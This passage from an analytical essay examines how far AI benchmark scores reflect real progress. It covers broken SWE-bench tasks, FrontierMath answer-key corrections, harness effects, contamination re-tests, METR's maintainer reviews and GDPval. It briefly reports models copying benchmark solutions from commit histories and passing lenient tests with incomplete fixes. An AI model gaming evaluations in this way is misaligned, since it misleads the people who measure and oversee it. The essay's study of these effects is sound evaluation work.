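In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the total), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Many of the faults are the same as before, but the reviewers also found misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

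The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%, which it could not have done if 30% of tasks were impossible. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Many of these could be among the roughly 69 tasks whose main fault is lenient tests, but at least 36 must have other main faults, such as tests that require unstated details. The model may have filled in those details by guesswork, or they may have been in its training data.

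According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

The broken tasks can't account for the whole rise, however. Suppose the newer model passed all 249 of them and the older model passed none, the split that would most favour the newer model. The newer model would still have solved 338 of the 482 sound tasks (70%). That is about twice as many as the older model, whose 170 passes would all have been on sound tasks (35%).

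This calculation does not correct for remembered or copied solutions to the sound tasks. Remembered solutions are probably the smaller problem, because when OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in its February study, it found far fewer leaks than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. The error from copying could grow as models improve, because more capable models are also better at finding answers that the testers forgot to remove. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder reports how many points copying added.

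### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A model can run code while working and submits a short program that returns its answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 and removed seven.

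The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% at the end of August 2026. But the last figure comes from the corrected set and the first two from the original, so part of the rise comes from the change of test. Only models with scores on both versions can show how large that part is:

| Model or system | Original set | Corrected set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 13% | 19.5% | 6.5 points |
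| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 35.4% | 72.5% | 37.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 39.6% | 78.0% | 38.4 points |
| Google's AI co-mathematician (May 2026) | 48% | 75.6% | 27.6 points |

GPT-5 Pro's original score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its corrected score and GPT-5.5 Pro's original score come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch's data file. The other figures are less certain because they come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that takes most of its corrected scores from a secondary leaderboard. Google's system had no cap on computing power when it scored 48%, unlike the other models. With about 40 problems, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence.

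The correction raised the newer models' scores much more than the older ones'. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the score rose by about 27 points on the original problems and by about 58 on the corrected ones, so the errors had hidden more than half of the gain. We'd expect this if the errors mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong, since only a model that can find the right answer would lose points that way.

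Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem. The models that had solved it were GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, all recent at the time. (The 13% for GPT-5 Pro predates this fix, so the correction in June may have helped it slightly less than the table suggests.)

Wrong answer keys may not account for the whole difference. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, or 38%. If GPT-5.5 Pro could solve 78% of the problems but got no credit on those 19, it would have scored about 48% on the original set, rather than the 39.6% it received. The gap could be chance, or the two tests may have differed in other ways. The faulty problems may also have been ones that models could solve, since wrong keys are easier to find in an AI-assisted review when the model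 can solve the problem.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, describes the model rankings as broadly similar on the original and corrected versions. GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's system swap places in the table, but they are only one problem apart on the corrected set.

Correcting the test set changed the apparent pace of progress a lot. Someone who follows the original scores up to April 2026 and then switches to the corrected set sees a rise of about four points a month from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and then about 14 points a month to GPT-6 Astra. On the corrected set alone, the rise slows from about nine points a month to about five. That slowdown isn't evidence that models were improving more slowly either, because Astra's score was already close to the maximum. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100%.

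### Problems that OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set. Epoch withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should score higher on those 28 than on the other 20.

Leaked solutions don't appear to explain most of the improvement on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. The groups are too small to rule out a modest leak, but leaked solutions are a poor explanation for a rise of more than 70 points on Tier 4.

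GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The answer counts because FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, but the problem required less original mathematics than its author had thought. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a newer test of problems that were still unsolved when Epoch chose them, so there were no known solutions to leak.

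### One model, several scores

The same model can also score differently on the same questions. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with different prompts and settings for how much the model varies its answers. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that range is not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings vary by about as much. A lead of three or four points from a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

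The harness matters more on tasks with many steps, because it determines which tools the model has. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles differ even more between two harnesses.

Scores can also depend on which company runs the model. Anyone can host an open model, and Epoch got different GPQA Diamond scores from different hosts for every open model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model scored the same at its low, medium and high levels. Epoch normally avoids counting failed requests as wrong answers but did so in this experiment, so the differences are larger than those on its own leaderboard. The way a tester connects to the model can also affect the score.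 MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own connection and the standard one.

These effects are often larger than the difference in scores between one release and the next. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in six months, but changing the harness can raise GPT-5's score by about twice as much. On the original FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%, which is a difference of one problem out of 48. Neither gain can show that the newer model is better unless the testers kept everything else the same.

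Gains over about two years are usually much larger than the effects of test conditions. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings. A gap that large is unusual, since Epoch AI finds that most developers' own GPQA scores are close to its results. Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% in 2026, which is about 28 points above Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38 above Epoch AI's. Only the treatment of refusals could cancel this gain. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5 scores about 56%, close to Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

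Test conditions can make the measured gain too large or too small. If a developer improves its harness with each release, scores rise even if the model stays the same. Customers who get the better harness benefit, but that gain doesn't come from the model. Faults at hosting companies reduce the measured gain because, according to Epoch, they are worst for newly released models, which is when testers most want a score. The hidden progress shows up in later runs, once the hosts have fixed their bugs.

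A fixed limit on how much text a model can read and write per problem can also hold back newer models more than older ones. In 2025, Epoch noticed that models were increasingly reaching this limit on FrontierMath, and in November it raised the limit tenfold. It then re-ran only some recent, strong models. Older models kept their scores from the tighter limit, so comparisons across the change may slightly overstate progress.

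Few testers publish enough to show whether these errors grow over time. Finding out would require running several generations of models with the same set of harnesses and checking whether the score differences between harnesses get larger. Epoch's finding that the harness matters most for weaker models suggests the differences might shrink. If so, a test with one basic harness would lower older models' scores more than newer models' and make the gain look larger than it was.

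## Re-testing models on new questions

An audit can show that answers leaked, but it rarely shows how many points the leaks added. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and give them to the same models. If the old scores depended on leaked answers, the models should score lower on the new questions. The drop should be about the same for older and newer models if leaks inflated all their scores equally, and largest for the newest models if the inflation grew over time. The comparison only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange.

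### ImageNet and GSM1k

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues re-tested programs that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers had been tuning such programs to the same ImageNet test for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and paid people to check them under the original instructions.

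Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, the program that made ImageNet famous in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The programs' ranking hardly changed, and the best program's lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 26.4 points to 28.2.

The drop could come from tuning to the old test, from harder photographs or from chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for only about one percentage point. Later programs lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas tuning should have hurt them most, since their developers had more time to adapt to the old test. Recht and colleagues also got almost exactly the original accuracies when they used only the easiest of the new photographs. They attribute the drop to the new test being slightly harder.

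This argument has a small weakness, because programs that score near the top naturally lose fewer points when a test gets harder. On the S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a change in difficulty that lowered AlexNet's score from 56.5% to 44.0% would leave the best program at about 75%, but it actually scored 72.2%. A little tuning may therefore explain that difference of two or three points, but not the 28-point gain from AlexNet to the best program.

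Language models can memorise a test if it appears in the huge amounts of web text they learn from. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked whether this had happened with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

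The two sets seem about equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved 4.4 new problems on average and 4.1 old ones.

The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models lost points at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time lost hardly any. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved over half of the new problems.

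So leaks didn't inflate the strongest models' scores the most, which would have happened if the error grew with each generation. Hugh Zhang and colleagues think this is because a model that can solve a problem gains nothing from remembering the answer. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop on the new questions, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data.

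But top models were already scoring over 95% on GSM8K, so leaked questions could hardly have raised their scores. Memorised answers could help much more on a test where the best models score 50%.

### Contests that take place after training

Student mathematics contests provide hard new problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives models each contest's problems within hours or days of the event, with four attempts per problem. It tested over 50 models on 162 problems from 2025.

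They also checked whether models had already seen the previous year's contest questions, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches the top 5% of students on one year's paper should also match roughly the top 5% on another's. On the 2024 AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected from their 2025 results, and one scored about 40 points higher. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

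Scores on the 2024 AIME therefore overstated how good many models were, but newer models also do better on new problems. Models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored less than 10% on the February 2025 HMMT. Reasoning models such as o1 scored much higher, and o1 came out before the contest, so it can't have learned the answers.

The highest scores are weaker evidence. GPT-5 got 88.3% on the same contest, but was released six months after it, when the answers were already online. Even a new contest can contain old ideas. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, though most were easy.

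The contests are also small. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four contests with 130 problems in total, and the paper gives a margin of error of 2.4 points. That margin counts four attempts at one problem as attempts at four different problems. Counting each problem once gives a margin of about five points. The rise from under 10% to 88% is still far larger than that, but the top three models are within a point of one another, so these results can't show which is best.

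By 2026, contests that ask only for a final answer were becoming too easy for the best models. The platform's second paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), adds contests from February and March of that year, along with written proofs and research-level problems. Proofs had been much harder for models. GPT-5 did well on final answers but earned only 38% of the points for its proofs on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

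Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that teaches data skills, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the US olympiad of March 2026, equivalent to 40 points out of 42, and that leading models had scored near zero a year earlier. The size of the rise is uncertain because the report is second-hand, the test had only six problems, and the marking differed between the two years. People alone marked the 2025 proofs, while *Beyond Benchmarks* lists both human experts and a jury of models as markers for 2026. Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the rise, because MathArena ran the test shortly after the contest.

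Results from programming contests are more mixed. The testing company Vals AI ran 40 models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. They averaged 60.8% on the 2024 problems, 56.4% on the 2025 problems and 52.9% on the 2026 problems. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 62.8% on the 2024 problems but only 41.7% on the 2026 ones. Leaks would produce this pattern, but so would a harder contest in 2026. Each year also has only a handful of problems.

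GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the 2026 problems, although the contest took place after its training data ended. That was 58 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex's score. On the 2024 problems, its lead could have been at most 37 points, because GPT-5.3 Codex scored 62.8%. If leaks did raise scores on the older problems, they made the progress between these two models look smaller than it was.

### Giving every model the same practice

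Testing a model on new questions can show whether its earlier score depended on leaked answers, but not whether it depended on training with similar questions. A student who has worked through dozens of old exam papers will do well on next year's paper too, perhaps without knowing the subject any better than a classmate who has never seen those papers.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the same effect in language models. Developers may add questions and answers to the training text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. A developer that does more of this will have higher scores, though neither practice is cheating.

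The researchers took 56 openly available base models, which are models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They estimated each one's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with a standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × amount of training text

The amount of text is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers then divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, since developers' reports began to mention this sort of practice in late 2023. To compare the groups, they fitted this formula to the scores:

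score = score from guessing + *α* × (log of compute above a threshold) + *θ* × (1 for newer models, 0 for older ones)

Here *α* is the gain from extra compute, and *θ* is the newer models' lead over older ones with the same compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between newer and older models' scores shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

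As a further check, the researchers gave practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the copies without practice, so practice alone can produce a lead as large as the one the newer models had.

### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

Much of the lead on MMLU came from the format. Usually, a model is shown four lettered options and picks a letter. In the alternative format, the model isn't shown the options, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

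This table gives the difference in points between newer and older models at equal compute:

| Test | Without a list of options | With lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The differences below two points are not statistically significant. Newer models did much better only when they had to choose from a list of answers. If they had memorised the answers, they should also have done better without the list. So at equal compute, the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but probably didn't know much more than the older ones.

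### Which advantage disappeared

After equal practice, newer models no longer had an average lead over older ones trained with *the same compute*, but scores in both groups still rose with compute. The fitted formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, almost all of it through compute. A newer model trained with ten times the compute of an older one should therefore still score higher.

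The researchers also compared the best score at each level of compute before and after the newer models came out. When all the models had equal practice, the improvement between the two periods shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Newer models also reached similar scores at a smaller size. Llama 3 8B, for example, took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and did about as well, but it has roughly a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

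These results are a serious objection to the claim that models learned more from the same compute, but a weaker one to the claim that new frontier models are more capable than old ones, because developers usually train the new ones with much more compute. The results also matter for claims about pace, because if many developers began adding practice at about the same time, scores would rise faster for a while even if models were improving at their usual rate in other ways.

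Practice counts as progress if it teaches a model something customers need. Customers with word problems to solve benefit from a model that has practised them, so I would count most of the lead on GSM8K as useful. I would count most of the lead on MMLU as not useful, because few customers need a model that is better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The newest models in the main experiment are from mid-2024. The researchers report similar results for 36 chat models and on harder tests, including GPQA, but their models came before the spread of reasoning models, which get much of their ability from practice on problems with checkable answers. Developers now use so much compute for that practice that it's hard to separate from the rest of training. The 2025 experiment doesn't show whether an old model given the same practice would catch up or would be too weak to learn much from it.

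### When rankings are more reliable than scores

Two of the same researchers then co-wrote *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), which ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The team tested each model twice on each benchmark, once as released and once after training on practice questions for that benchmark.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree when they rank the same models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

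After practice, a single component explained 86% of the variation in scores across the 61 models. This is some evidence for a general factor, and it suggests that part of the apparent specialisation comes from uneven preparation. Claude models' strength on agentic tasks might be partly due to such preparation. But the models tested range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the component may mostly reflect size.

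Moritz Hardt co-authored both studies and has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and that they have driven progress anyway. The 2026 study gives one reason they could drive progress despite their flaws. In older fields such as image recognition, small changes to the test often changed accuracy a lot, but the models usually kept the same ranking, as they did on the new ImageNet test.

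Hardt doesn't think this makes every ranking of language models reliable. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page about his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that models differ in how much test-like data they saw in training, which "threatens the validity of model rankings". In short, he thinks a ranking can be sound even if the scores aren't, provided the models had similar preparation.

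That condition is hard to meet for the models people most want to compare, because equal practice requires enough access to retrain each model, and outsiders generally don't have that for the latest GPT or Claude. Testing after equal practice also measures something different from an ordinary test. A buyer who plans to use a model as it is needs to know how good it is without extra practice. Guanhua Zhang and his co-authors accept this and recommend their method for choosing a model to adapt.

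### Puzzles that are supposed to be new

Another way to deal with practice is to design a test on which it should help very little. The ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt at this. In the first two versions, each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and change its colour. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

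Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The type of puzzle was not new to the models, although the grids in the hidden test may still have been. Developers can train on the public tasks and generate any number of similar ones. Such practice could account for much of the 92-point rise, which memorised answers explain poorly.

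ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions. A model has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, and it loses points if it needs many more moves than people do. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, while the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than 0.4%, although it got 98% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

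Its skill with grids did not carry over to the games. But the games also require exploration and planning over many moves, so this is not a matched re-test like GSM1k. The foundation designs each version to be hard for current models, so a low first score is partly intentional, as it was for Humanity's Last Exam.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly too. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. Comparing the 99.9% score with Opus 5's 30.2% would more than double Astra's apparent lead, from 32.5 points to 69.7. The higher score is still a real result for anyone who can use Astra with that software.

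Developers had well over a year to prepare for the format of ARC-AGI-2 before the 95.0% result, and more than five months to prepare for that of ARC-AGI-3 before Astra's result, though the individual tasks may have remained secret. The clearest comparison would be to run several generations of models on a new version the day it comes out. If Astra did much better than older models on a format no developer had seen, practice on that format could not be the reason.

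### Problems without a published answer

Some questions in research mathematics have no known answer that could leak. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget, and three other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses another Epoch set of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

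Astra's two solutions are strong evidence that it can sometimes solve open problems in mathematics. Practice may have helped it, but training helps mathematicians too. The remaining worry is that someone had already solved one of the problems without the organisers knowing. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Pro found a paper that helped with a FrontierMath problem and that the problem's author did not know about.

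The results are much less informative about how often Astra succeeds. Its success rate was 3% (two out of 68), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. The results are also weak evidence that Astra is better than the other three models. If all four were equally good and each solution came from one of them at random, the same model would get both about a quarter of the time.

First Proof, from February 2026, used ten problems from eleven mathematicians' own unpublished research, so the answers had never been online. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on them for a week and said that five of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Experts needed days to check the proofs, and soon questioned some that had looked convincing at first.

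Even five confirmed proofs out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. OpenAI's week of work also isn't comparable with an older model's single attempt. A company that uses more time and computing power on each new set of problems could solve more of them without having a better model.

A few successes can therefore show that models can do original mathematics, but not that they are steadily getting better at it. Showing steady improvement would require testing several generations of models on the same unsolved problems, with the same budget and at about the same time, because once someone publishes Astra's two solutions, a later model could have read them.

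Astra failed to solve the 66 problems left in Epoch's set, so they are probably harder on average than the original 68. If a future model solves two of them under the same conditions, the count will show no improvement, even though the model may well be better than Astra.

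## Finished work judged by experts

Most paid work has to satisfy somebody, whereas a proof only has to be valid. A bug fix can pass every test and still be too messy to keep, and a report can contain the right figures in a form that no client would accept. Programs are bad at judging this, so some researchers ask experienced people to decide whether models' work is good enough.

### Repairs that pass the tests

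METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that OpenAI audited. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn (machine learning), one on Sphinx (documentation) and one on pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

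METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed. It asked them to review as usual but to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning that they accept its work half as often as human work that the projects had accepted before.

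After this adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, acceptance was on average 24.2 points lower than the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the maintainers would have refused roughly two in five of the passing changes. The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes and has a margin of about 13 points either way. Depending on the true figure, the gap could be from about 18 to 30 points. Even a gap of 18 points means that a model with a score of 60% can't be expected to resolve 60% of real software problems by itself.

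Many of the rejected changes were just untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's audit found dozens of tasks whose tests require details that nobody asked for. METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one task. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changes the results. But METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random, so the true error rate could be higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

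The difference looks larger when METR converts the results into time horizons:

| Model | Tasks passed, out of 95 | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

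METR estimates the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about sevenfold. These horizons are rough because the tasks vary little in length and METR had to extend the fitted curves well beyond the data.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers, doesn't think such gaps should reassure sceptics very much, because when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes fast (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals eight to 17 months of progress. But this holds only if the horizon based on maintainers' judgments grows as quickly as the one based on tests, and METR's estimate of the difference in doubling times is too uncertain to show whether it does.

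### What a refused change is worth

METR warns against reading the refusals as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. METR therefore compared models' first drafts with human work that had already been accepted. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions.

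In an earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its code changes and judged that none was ready to use.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to conclude that passing changes are never ready. Even if half of all passing changes were ready, a sample of four would include none of them one time in 16. The standard was also stricter than in the 2026 study, because METR counted missing tests and documentation as faults, and all four changes lacked important tests. The tasks were much bigger too. METR says the human versions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in its later sample.

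The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing changes. The original developers averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the model might have done roughly two-thirds of the work. The estimate is a guess by people who hadn't written the original code, and it leaves out the time a developer would spend reading the model's version before deciding what to fix. Still, a model could save its users some time even if nobody would accept its changes as they are.

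### Whether the gap is growing

The gap between tests and maintainers only threatens claims about how much models have improved if it is growing. METR estimates that acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automated score did. The standard error is 5.5, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, and it changes a good deal with the choice of data:

| Data used | Shortfall in yearly gain, in points | Standard error |
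|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without the 68% adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. Restricting the data to leading models removes only GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on this benchmark when it came out, and cuts the shortfall by more than half. METR itself calls the evidence for a slower trend weak.

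Another problem with reading the shortfall as bad news about newer models is that refusing a fixed share of passing work takes more points off a high score than a low one, as in the invented example of the lenient grader. In METR's figures, the gap of 24.2 points is about 43% of the models' average automated score, and a straight line through the five automated scores rises by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had refused 43% of every model's passing changes, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 less than the automated score.

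METR's 9.6 is slightly below that. Without the adjustment for fussiness, the same calculation predicts a shortfall of 17 or 18 points, compared with METR's 15.5. So a constant share of refusals is enough to explain the slower gain, and there is no sign that newer models' passing code is worse than that of older ones. Acceptance grew more slowly in points but at about the same rate in percentage terms. The data are too noisy to rule out that the share grew or shrank somewhat, but they give no reason to believe it did.

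The reasons for rejection also shifted. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many code changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Yes-or-no decisions don't capture that kind of improvement. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and found much the same gap and trend.

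### Five points and a flat line

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about METR's study, is much more pessimistic. It argues that acceptance may have jumped in late 2024 but hasn't risen since early 2025, and concludes that language models have not become better at programming for over a year.

The post compares three descriptions of the acceptance rates: a gently rising line, a single step in late 2024, and a flat line (no change). It leaves out each of the five models in turn, fits each description to the other four, and predicts the missing model's acceptance rate. The average squared error is 0.0129 for the rising line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the flat line, where lower is better.

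Taking the square roots of these numbers gives a typical error of 11.4 points for the rising line, 10.8 for the step and 10.0 for the flat line. The flat line was the most accurate by less than a point and a half, based on five predictions.

The test also puts any sloping line at a disadvantage when there are so few models. Four of the five came out in 2025. When the method leaves out the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, the line has to extend back eight months before the earliest model it was fitted to, where it can miss by more than a flat line can. One commenter made a similar point about why the simplest description scored best.

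The supposed plateau is also shorter than a year. It covers four models released over about seven months, and the rest of the year passed between the last release and the blog post. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated score rose by about 13 points. If reviewers had rejected the same share of passing work from each model, acceptance should have risen by about seven points. The standard error for the difference between two models' adjusted acceptance rates is roughly nine points, so a real gain of that size could easily go undetected.

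Other commenters objected that GPT-5, the only OpenAI model in the data, pulls down the right-hand end of the chart. They pointed out that acceptance rises across the three versions of Claude Sonnet. Several added that models released after the study were obviously better in their own work. The blog's author replies in a postscript that people said the same throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

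That is a fair reply to the anecdotes, but missing data about later models can't be evidence that they failed to improve, either. Experts have judged the work of later models in other fields.

### Professional work, compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files, calls for a document, spreadsheet or similar product, and takes an expert about seven hours.

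For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and rank unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by models. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the expert's.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original 2025 results with 47.6%, and the best model in updated results scored roughly 74%. Successive OpenAI models improved at a roughly even pace. With 220 tasks, chance explains a difference of six or seven points at most, so the newer models' lead is too large to be chance.

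Ties count as successes, so a score of 50% doesn't quite mean that a model is as good as a professional. If two equally good experts tied in 10% of comparisons, each would score 55%. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

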